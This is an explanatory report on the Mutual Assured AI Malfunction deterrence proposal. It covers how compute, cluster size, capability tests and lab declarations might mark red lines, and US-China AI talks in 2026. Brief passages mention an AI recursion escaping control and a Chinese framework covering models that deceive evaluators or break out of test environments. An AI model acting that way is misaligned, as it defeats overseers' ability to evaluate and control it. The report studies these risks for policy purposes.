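# Transparency and inspection measures for AI deterrence thresholds

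## Deterrence by threatened sabotage and why its thresholds are hard to see

An AI deterrence threshold, or red line, is a point in a rival's AI development that a state says, or others believe, would give that state grounds for sabotage or attack. Transparency and inspection measures would let rivals see whether a project has reached that point. Researchers have proposed that governments declare large AI projects to one another, open data centers to inspectors, build chips that report on their own use, and use AI systems for some of the inspection work.

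The idea of deterrence by threatened sabotage comes chiefly from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that powerful states will sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage can keep such bids from starting. For this to work, each side needs a way to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

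### Training runs, compute and data centers

Developers create AI models by training them. During a training run, software repeatedly gives the model examples or tasks, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts its parameters, the many numbers that determine what the model does. A frontier training run aims to produce a model at least as good as the best in existence. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. The same chips can do both training and inference, so an outsider who counts the chips in a building learns how much computing they could do but little about which kind.

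Compute is the processing power that either job uses. Engineers measure a training run's compute in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers stored with a decimal point. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP a second without pausing performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day. A hundred thousand of these chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^26 in a hundred days. Real runs fall short of this total because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

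Developers get thousands of chips working on one problem by connecting them with fast networks in data centers. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. They also cite studies that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its score on standard tests. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects from a small number of makers, and large clusters of them need heavy power supplies and cooling plants. Most proposals for watching AI projects therefore start from the hardware, although a correlation across many models does not determine what any single run will produce.

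### Why a rival's lead could look like a threat

If AI systems can do much of the work that people now do, a country with more chips in effect has a larger workforce, which strengthens both its economy and its army. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI might help a state find an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defense that works. The enemy could then no longer count on striking back after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one state is so far ahead that it can dictate terms to the others, a "strategic monopoly."

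An intelligence recursion could open such a gap quickly. This is fully autonomous AI research and development, in which many AI systems work together to design their successors. The paper distinguishes it from present practice, in which AI assists human researchers. It gives the example of a single AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. 10,000 copies of that AI would form a research staff that works without stopping. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into one year.

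A recursion could also escape the control of the state that started it, which the authors think is likely if it runs at full speed with today's safeguards. They contrast the double-digit percentage risks that leaders in a race might accept with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

If the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dictate to everyone else. A rival government can therefore want the project stopped without predicting which will happen. But it must believe that a recursion, or something equally decisive, is close and would work, and reasonable governments could differ about that. Similar fears have led people to consider preventive attacks before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes against the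 Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues name their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. They say that AI superpowers are already in a MAIM situation, since large AI projects are easy to spy on and damage, and they advise on how to keep that situation stable.

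The paper argues that such projects are easy to damage, partly because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. By its estimate, building one underground takes three to five times as long and pushes total spending to several hundred billion dollars. It also makes cooling the site and adding chips later harder. Even a buried site has staff whom a rival can bribe or blackmail, and software that it can attack. The nearest precedent in the paper is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Training runs may be even easier to sabotage, because their results are hard to predict and a disappointing model does not prove that anyone tampered with it. This uncertainty helps the saboteur, but it also means that a developer may suspect sabotage in an honest failure, a drawback the paper does not discuss at length.

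Their example of an escalation ladder runs from the mildest act to the gravest:

| Rung | Actions against the rival |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on an AI developer's workplace messages, staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's trained parameters; quietly degrading training runs; making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them; deleting code |
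| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on data centers or power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centers; threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI |

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that strikes are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. To keep the standoff from becoming a war, it recommends that governments make the escalation ladder explicit, so that each side knows in advance what the other is ready to do and does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of something larger. It also recommends that states develop better cyberattacks, so that they have less need of missiles, and put large data centers far from cities. It calls for stopping chip smuggling because deterrence presumes a small number of rational players. It also proposes formal understandings against fortifying data centers, modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty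 of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

### The missing trigger

The ladder's thresholds, such as the one between covert and overt sabotage, mark how far the attacker has gone rather than what would provoke the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a general test for provocation, which is that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. The trigger therefore depends on the rival's beliefs, which a state cannot observe directly. Their list of open-ended problems includes defining escalation thresholds, watching rival projects, and adapting verification as AI changes. There is a separate dispute over which measurable quantity could stand in for "unacceptable risk."

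Timing makes the thresholds harder to see. Under this kind of deterrence, a rival government would probably attack before a project nears completion, because afterwards it may be too late. The government must therefore judge what the project will become from signs such as the size of a building or the hiring of certain scientists. A company that only wants to sell a better chatbot may show much the same signs.

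A government judging whether a rival has crossed a threshold can make two kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm, which under MAIM could lead to a cyberattack or worse on an innocent project. It can also miss a real crossing, in which case the threatened response may never come, and a state that expects its rivals to miss things has less reason to hold back. With the same evidence, a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. For example, treating every very large data center as suspect would miss little but raise many false alarms, while waiting for proof would avoid most false alarms but might mean acting too late. Only better evidence can reduce both errors, and critics of MAIM doubt that rivals can observe each other well enough to get it.

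### What the proposal says about transparency

In a few paragraphs on transparency, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the ability to sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections and other openness from its rival, so that it doesn't have to base its decisions on espionage alone. A rival that wants to keep building more capable AI also has reason to agree, because openness makes a mistaken attack on it less likely. The immediate aim is to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that only run consumer services, and so make blanket sabotage less likely.

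This bargain needs two conditions that receive little argument in the paper. The inspected state must believe that a clean result will actually call off the attack, and it must lose less by letting inspectors in than it would risk by keeping them out. The paper's own account of sabotage makes the second condition harder to meet. Espionage is the first rung of the ladder partly because it shows the saboteur what to target, and an inspector who learns how a data center's power, cooling and software fit together has gathered the same information.

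Proponents of deterrence by threatened sabotage cite the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, describing it as a system of unarmed overflights that showed neither side was hiding missile deployments. The workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describe a more modest scope, in which members may fly observation aircraft to collect data on some military capabilities and activities. The treaty is a reasonable example of mutual observation by consent, but its method is less useful for AI. An aircraft can photograph a missile, but a photograph of a data center shows the roof, cooling units and power connection, not the training run inside. The treaty's later history is also discouraging, since the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

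Hendrycks and colleagues propose using AI inspectors because human ones may accidentally learn secrets and take them home. An AI system on the site would read the code and the commands given to the machines, then issue either a confidential report or a simple compliance verdict, which could be as little as a yes or no on whether the facility is creating new destabilizing models. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" and see a long-term use for it, when advanced AI may need less compute and less centralized sites, and hardware alone will reveal less.

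The same passage distinguishes espionage, in which one side gathers information by itself, from verification, in which several parties gather it together. Here, verification means evidence, obtained with the inspected state's cooperation, that the state is keeping to a stated rule. The passage pairs these with two ways of stopping a project, sabotage by one state and off-switches that several states would control jointly, and calls for all four. Espionage needs nobody's permission and leaves the other side guessing what its rival knows. Verification requires a rule that both sides have accepted, but it can reassure as well as accuse because both see the same evidence.

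MAIM does not supply that rule. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that deterrence needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, and they dismiss a voluntary moratorium on AI development partly because such a treaty would be toothless without verification. Yet an inspector sent to confirm that a site is not "destabilizing" needs to know what to look for, and the two governments would need to agree on that first. Deterrence would therefore also require negotiation on this point, with both parties under threat. The paper's more detailed ideas for watching hardware, such as tamper-evident cameras and chips that report their location, appear in a separate chapter on keeping chips from terrorists and small rogue states.

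### Ways of checking, as researchers sorted them in 2024

The paper that proposed MAIM cites some earlier research on verification. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) examined how countries could detect unauthorized AI development and unauthorized data centers under an international agreement. They sorted the methods by what each requires of the inspected state.

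National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it can use without anyone's permission. The term comes from US-Soviet arms control. Wasil and colleagues write that, for AI, these can detect large infrastructure and unusual patterns in energy use, hardware imports and financial transactions. They are poor at finding violations that exist only in software, and determined concealment may defeat them.

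Access-dependent methods, such as on-site inspection, give firmer reassurance but require the inspected government to let people in. Hardware-dependent methods rely on special features in the chips or the equipment around them. These methods could in principle come close to a guarantee, but an agreement would also have to deal with the large existing stock of chips that lack such features. Wasil and colleagues present the methods as complements that cover each other's gaps, and they rate some as ready for use and others as needing more research.

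Much of MAIM's difficulty is that a suspicious state can detect buildings and electricity use on its own, but the threshold that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors, AI systems doing AI research without people, is an activity inside the software. To observe it, the state needs either its rival's consent or a spy. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* gave a related warning in 2023 that hardware controls were likely to be insufficient against misuse, given better algorithms, further training of existing models and the spread of openly available ones.

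### Where Washington and Beijing stand

As of late November 2026, the United States and China had no agreement in force allowing either to inspect the other's AI projects. They had a dialogue and the promise of a hotline. Teams from the two countries first held talks, reported in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the talks "very successful". President Xi Jinping then visited the White House, and the governments announced the results separately on September 25 and 26.

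*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) prints the White House and Beijing announcements side by side. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said they would cover risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the same purpose. Both texts included a bilateral channel for incidents. Readers could take "Super Intelligence" in its technical sense of AI far beyond human ability, but here it just means AI.

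The November exchange took place around a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19. In a speech beforehand, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the United States wanted to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Sharing test methods would help anyone who later had to write a common definition of a dangerous model, but neither government would learn from it what the other is training.

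After the summit, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither that report nor Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a way to check compliance, a separate session of the dialogue, or a working incident channel. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* still expected officials to settle the channel's details in the following days. Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) had noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

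Such a channel could still matter to deterrence, because a government that has just seen a strange cyberattack could ask about it before escalating. But the channel works only if the state that had the incident chooses to report it, and a state secretly approaching a rival's red line would have a strong reason to stay quiet.

In public, Xi and Trump differ on AI governance. Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report from the state news agency Xinhua in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A bilateral exchange of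 evidence could fit both positions because it need not involve a global regulator, but neither leader proposed such an exchange in these reports. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

American officials expected little from talks with China from the start. Before the year's first Trump-Xi summit, in May, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said in an interview carried by Fox Business (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*) that talks were worth having but the results would be "a little bit limited", because each country still has to protect itself against the other. He thought the two countries could agree on cyber standards, since neither government wants rogue actors to have cyber tools.

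Researchers are slightly further along than the diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the summit, argues that verification could let each country make safety commitments with more confidence that the other is keeping its own. It also draws on past cooperation to explore how far verification could go.

The governments at least recognize some of the same dangers. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, says a Chinese standards committee's safety framework now covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The first of these is close to the recursion that MAIM is mainly meant to deter. The framework is only guidance, however. Chinese regulators can examine training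 data and algorithms, but no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a lab while a model is in training. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a role, but it remains a proposal. A foreign inspector would be asking for access that neither government's rules yet guarantee to independent evaluators at home.

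## Which measurable quantities could mark a threshold

Because MAIM's trigger is a rival's belief, two governments that wanted a common threshold would have to tie it to something they can measure. The main candidates are the compute used in a single training run, the size of a chip cluster, a model's scores on tests of particular abilities, and the share of AI research that AI systems do. Cluster size is the easiest for outsiders to see, but it is the least closely related to what rival governments fear.

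| Quantity | What it measures | Who can observe it | When it gives warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Arithmetic spent on producing one model | The developer exactly, others by estimate | During the run at best, often afterwards |
| Cluster size | The most computing a site could do | Foreign governments, from satellites, heat, power supply and chip sales | Before any run starts, while builders are at work |
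| Tested capability | What a finished model can do | Anyone with access to the model | After training, and for outsiders usually after release |
| Share of AI research done by AI | How far AI development still depends on people | The laboratory, from its own records | Mostly after the automation has happened |

### Compute and chip counts

A run's compute is the product of four numbers: how many chips it uses, how many FLOP each chip can perform per second, what fraction of that speed the chips reach on average (their utilization), and how long the run lasts. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, keeps them at 35 percent utilization, and trains for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

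100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

These are round figures for illustration and do not describe a real site. The next table keeps the chip speed and the 90 days the same and varies the other two numbers.

| Chips | 20% utilization | 35% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.8 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
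| 200,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 |

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, so an outside observer's errors multiply. A government that knows only that a site has between 50,000 and 200,000 chips, running at 20 to 50 percent utilization, could estimate anywhere from 0.8 to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were 3 × 10^26, it could not tell whether the run would reach about a quarter of the limit or more than double it. It would also have to guess the length of the run. Crossing a threshold also causes no visible change at the site. In the first example, the developer passes 10^26 FLOP after about 33 days, and the building looks the same afterward.

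Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect that frontier companies track their compute closely, because they have to manage costs and reserve hardware months ahead. But many of these companies stopped publishing the compute of their main training runs in 2024, and the figures are commercially sensitive because they show competitors how much compute a company has and how well it uses it. A rival government would therefore depend on a declaration from the developer, which some laws already require above a set amount of compute. A fixed compute threshold would also need regular revision, since better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute.

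Chip clusters are easier to see from abroad. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors keep large quantities of compute, using sources such as satellite images, infrared sensing, intercepted communications, human sources and chip supply chain records. The report compares this to tracking material for nuclear weapons. It also cites an Electric Power Research Institute projection that a single training run could need between 4 and 14 gigawatts by 2030, and a site with that much power would be very hard to hide.

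Cluster size gives the earliest warning of the four quantities, but it only sets an upper limit on what a site could do and does not distinguish training from inference. Power measurements could help tell them apart. Fist and colleagues explain that training tends to draw more power, with large peaks when all the chips work in step, while inference draws less and more evenly. They write that it is an open question whether the method would still work if an operator deliberately disguised the workload. The method also requires meters in the building, so a government would need its rival's consent.

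### Tests of what a model can do

A capability threshold would measure the danger more directly. In *Red Lines*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) argues that the United States should judge Chinese AI by what it can do instead of concentrating on how far it trails American models. He reasons that a Chinese system able to run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. He suggests policymakers could ask, for instance, whether a measure would delay Chinese AI from sustaining certain kinds of autonomous cyber exploitation by 2028.

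Remler's six recommendations cover testing, warnings and cooperation with allies. The harsher tools he mentions are export controls and investment restrictions, and he does not propose triggers for sabotage, despite the title. He first recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. When he wrote, it had published three, each weeks or months late. He concedes that tests do not yet fully support thresholds of this kind.

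American officials could do this testing because Chinese developers usually let anyone download their models. The officials would not have access to a model that a company keeps for its own use. Seventy-two hours after release is fast for warning users but may be far too late for deterrence, because a model that is good at AI research is useful to its developer as soon as it exists. Fist and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose how much better their internal models are than their public ones.

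Test scores are an imperfect measure even with full access. Chan and colleagues note that test questions can leak into training data, that results depend on the software around the model, and that a model can max out a test. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had maxed out all of the company's cyber evaluations. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has run into the same problem with its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its tasks at the time. If two governments had set a threshold at one week of work, they could not have used those tasks to check it.

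The threat of sabotage would also change what developers want from a test. A high score now helps a company sell its products and recruit staff. If a high score might bring a cyberattack, the company would prefer a low one, which it could get by testing with poor software or choosing easy comparisons. A government that began acting on published scores would then miss more threshold crossings.

Tests can, however, show that AI research is becoming automatable before companies have reorganized around it. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar time budget of five to seven days. Because the experiment covered only one problem and the company tested its own models, the result is better evidence that AI can automate some research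 than that it can do so generally.

### Is there an unmistakable line?

All of these quantities rise gradually, which is the basis of an objection to MAIM in Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is an unmistakable event that calls for an immediate response, and AI development has no such event. A state can use what strategists call salami slicing, advancing by small steps, none of which seems worth a war, until it has gained what the threat was supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would draw its line if the United States moved gradually toward AI far beyond human ability.

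They add that training AI models currently looks like normal business while firing missiles at data centers does not, so any threshold would have to overcome a strong presumption in favor of the developer. They also doubt that a rival could judge a model's offensive abilities even if it were developed openly. They mention that the United States, instead of accepting MAIM, might protect its AI projects, promise massive retaliation, and deliberately make its progress hard for others to judge.

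Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does include a threshold. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation of AI with no human involvement, which the original proposal calls an intelligence recursion. They agree that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) is too vague to influence anyone.

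They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but the threat still seems to deter rivals. Laws also govern behavior with imprecise words such as "reasonable." On this view, governments can start with a rough line and clarify it through regular talks, and if the talks fail, a government can use early, limited sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far.

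Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a vague threat can deter, but in their cyber example the vague part is the response. If an attack shut down the American power grid, Washington would know at once. A recursion would take place on a rival's computers and might cause no visible harm until it had succeeded, so the observing government would be unsure whether the line had been crossed at all. That is much worse than being unsure how the other side would react. The legal comparison has a similar gap. A court can compel the parties to produce evidence before it decides what was reasonable, and no such court exists between Washington and Beijing.

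Using sabotage as a message depends on the same missing evidence. It works if the rival was running a recursion and understands why its project failed. A developer doing ordinary work would learn only that someone had attacked it, and might not learn even that if the sabotage were covert.

### Why chip counts do not show a recursion

Recursion is a way of using chips and needs no special building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at once. If each copy needed ten chips, they would fill the 100,000-chip cluster described above. If each needed one, they would use a tenth of the cluster and leave the rest for customers. The site would look the same from overhead in both cases.

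Power meters would be less useful for detecting AI-run research than they are for separating training from inference. An AI that does research by writing code and analyzing results is running inference, just as a chatbot is when it answers a customer. The experiments it ordered would include training, but so would those of human researchers.

In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, an apparent co-author of the MAIM proposal writes that a recursion would probably take months and be "discernible." David Abecassis, another critic of the proposal, argued that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that if this proves wrong, transparency would let states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins.

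An earlier line would give more time but would again face Wildeford and Delaney's objection about gradual progress. Chan and colleagues describe AI research automation as a range, from AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage of the work. Full autonomy is the far end of this range, and according to Hendrycks and Khoja, most frontier companies plan to reach it. A line well short of full autonomy would fall within work that companies in both countries already do and openly advertise.

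The share of research tasks that AI has automated may also be a poor guide to how close the danger is. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could take over most research tasks while one human job, such as choosing the overall direction, still limits the pace. Automating that last job could speed up progress dramatically, but a government tracking the share might see only a small increase.

### What laboratories report about themselves

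Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. The one most closely tied to chips is how a company divides its compute among training, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. If internal inference grows much faster than customer use, AI may be taking over more of the research. Outsiders can try to estimate this split roughly from public spending figures, but only the company knows the details.

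Other measures are harder to interpret. A fall in the number of researchers at a company, for example, might mean that AI has replaced some of them. But people may become more valuable just before full automation, because each can direct a large amount of AI work, so the number could stay high or even rise. The share of research spending that goes to compute should increase with automation, but it also increases when a company pays for a bigger training run.

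The measure that best fits the definition of recursion may be a list of the actions that AI systems are allowed to take without human approval. If the list included starting large training runs, that would be direct evidence that people were giving up decisions about AI development. Inspectors could read the list without learning how the models work, though it can reveal a company's security practices. Practice may also differ from the list, because people may grant exceptions freely or approve every request without checking it.

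In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads," under human supervision, was 26 percent in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had achieved an "automated research intern," which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

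Chinese companies make similar claims. Remler reports that MiniMax estimated that a model it released in March 2026 handled 30 to 50 percent of its own development workflow. This doesn't show that MiniMax was ahead of Anthropic, whose figure was 26 percent, because the two companies are counting different things. The choice of measure also matters within one company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May, three months before the index put the share of research that Claude led at 26 percent. Anthropic would be well past a threshold of "half of AI research" if it were measured by merged code, but still short of it if it were measured by research led.

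No independent organization appears to publish a comparable series. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies would collect most of the proposed data themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention, a milder danger than sabotage. They recommend that third parties corroborate the figures and that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. These totals would protect company secrets, but a rival government could not use them to tell which project to worry about.

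Experts also disagree about what the figures mean. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### Attempts to write a threshold for automated research

Chan and colleagues quote several thresholds for automated research that AI companies already have in their safety policies. Anthropic's is met when two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, happen in one. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. METR's (2025) pilot survey of forecasters defined rapid acceleration as more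 than three times the previous rate of progress, a higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling.

These thresholds would work badly as triggers for sabotage. Anthropic's threshold measures the pace of progress over a whole year, so outsiders could confirm it only after months of faster progress, by which time a recursion might be well advanced. OpenAI's compares the company with its own past, which outsiders cannot do. Companies also set such thresholds to add safeguards early, when a false alarm does little harm. If a rival treated the same threshold as grounds for attack, a false alarm would do great harm, and companies would have a reason to raise their thresholds or stop publishing them.

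Fist and colleagues do not supply numbers either. They recommend that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, write guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk from AI systems doing AI research. Crossing one would lead officials to consider moving researchers and compute into safety work, defenses and wider use of existing AI. In a footnote they give examples, expressly not as proposals:

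- a rate of improvement from one model to the next, on tests that models have not yet maxed out;
- an AI-developed method that efficiently breaks a major encryption system;
- an effective biological weapon, designed and made with AI's help, that costs less than a set amount of commercial equipment to produce;
- one or more incidents in which a misaligned AI causes more than a set amount of harm.

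Of the four examples, only the rate of improvement is tied to the research process. The other three are crossed only after a dangerous ability or an accident appears, so they give no warning of the recursion that produced it. But experts already dispute whether the rate has changed. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while the index kept by Epoch AI, an independent research organization, showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

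They argue for writing thresholds anyway because people who disagree about whether AI research will ever accelerate can still agree on what should happen if it does. This could apply to governments too, since a government gives up little by accepting a threshold it never expects to reach. Fist and colleagues want the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for automated research and to begin discussing which verification technologies the two countries would use.

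## Declaring large training runs and checking the declarations

Two governments could exchange declarations listing the large AI projects that they or their companies are running. This would give each side information about training runs that otherwise only the developers have. A false declaration is as easy to write as a true one, so a declaration is of little use unless the other side can check it.

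### What a declaration would contain

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would have organizations declare the large AI clusters they own and what they run on them. By large-scale use they mean thousands of AI chips working for several months, and they leave the exact threshold to policymakers. For the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier compute example, a declaration might look like this:

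| Entry | Illustrative content | What could expose a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Address and owner of the data center | Satellite images, inspectors |
| Chips | 100,000, by type and serial number | A count on site, sales records |
| Dates | Start date and an expected length of 90 days | Power use |
| Compute | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 35 percent utilization | Chip numbers and running time, recomputation |
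| Purpose | Training a general-purpose model for customers | Examination of the code and data |
| Fingerprint | Hashes of the code, the data and each saved version of the model | Recomputation |

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the string, and nobody can work backward from the string to the file. A developer can therefore disclose the hash of a model's parameters without revealing the parameters, and cannot later pass off a different model as the declared one.

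Baker and colleagues would also have developers declare the actual parameters, training data and code, but only to protected computers that both sides trust and that release little more than a compliance verdict. The rival government would see information closer to what the table lists. It could receive this directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they verified each other's nuclear commitments, or through a third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

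A declaration filed with the finished model comes too late for deterrence, so the developer would need to file its plan before the run starts, add hashes as it saves versions of the model, and file the final hash at the end. Developers could do this because they reserve hardware months ahead. But runs crash, restart, and go on longer than planned when the results are good, so a scheme would have to allow amendments, and each one would give the other side reason to worry.

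Declaring where a country does its most advanced AI work also gives rivals a list of targets. Baker and colleagues answer that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and shielding could reduce the danger. Shielding conflicts with the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states agree not to fortify data centers. But declaring the largest sites would probably reveal little, because satellites can already see them.

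### Reporting rules that already exist

Some governments already require AI developers to report to them, and they use compute to decide which developers the rules cover.

| Rule | Trigger | Main reporting duty | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | In application since August 2025 |
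| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations in training, or a cluster able to perform 10^20 per second | Report training activities, security measures, test results and large clusters to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
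| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

The start date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The EU presumes that a model above its threshold has "high-impact capabilities," but the developer can argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. The example cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three days.

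The revoked American order came closest to the declaration a rival would want. It applied to companies that planned to train a model above the threshold as well as those already doing so, and it covered hardware. The example cluster has exactly the capacity the order named. The two state laws use compute mainly to decide which companies they cover, and they require those companies to provide information about safety but not to announce training runs. California requires its largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are relevant to automated AI research, but the companies assess the risks themselves.

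Reports to one's own government normally stay with the officials who receive them, so a rival does not see them. The EU law provides for a public list of models with systemic risk, but Beijing could not learn from it what is in training or where. The law also applies to models that companies put on the EU market and exempts systems built solely for military or national security purposes. A secret state project, the kind a rival would fear most, could therefore fall outside the law entirely.

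Sharing the reports would not fix this, because a government that approved of a dangerous project would have a reason to help hide it, so its rival could not rely on its word. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that even domestic enforcement depends on self-reporting, because regulators have no technical means of verifying a training run.

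Domestic rules could still support an international scheme, because a government can only declare what its companies do if it can make them report it. Baker and colleagues add that reporting duties could help assign blame after a violation. A government that promptly reported a company's violation would look innocent, while one that stayed silent might look complicit.

### Declared and undeclared use

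Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to show that declared uses of compute comply with the rules, which means checking that the developer did what it said and then that what it did was allowed. The second is to show that there are no large undeclared uses, either on clusters that the state has declared or on hidden ones. They adapted this division from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections.

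Baker and colleagues treat a verification scheme's chance of catching a violation as roughly that of its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat needs only one gap. Even a perfect check of declared training runs would do little good if the same state could run an undeclared one in a secret data center. Finding hidden sites relies on other methods, such as intelligence and tracking chip sales.

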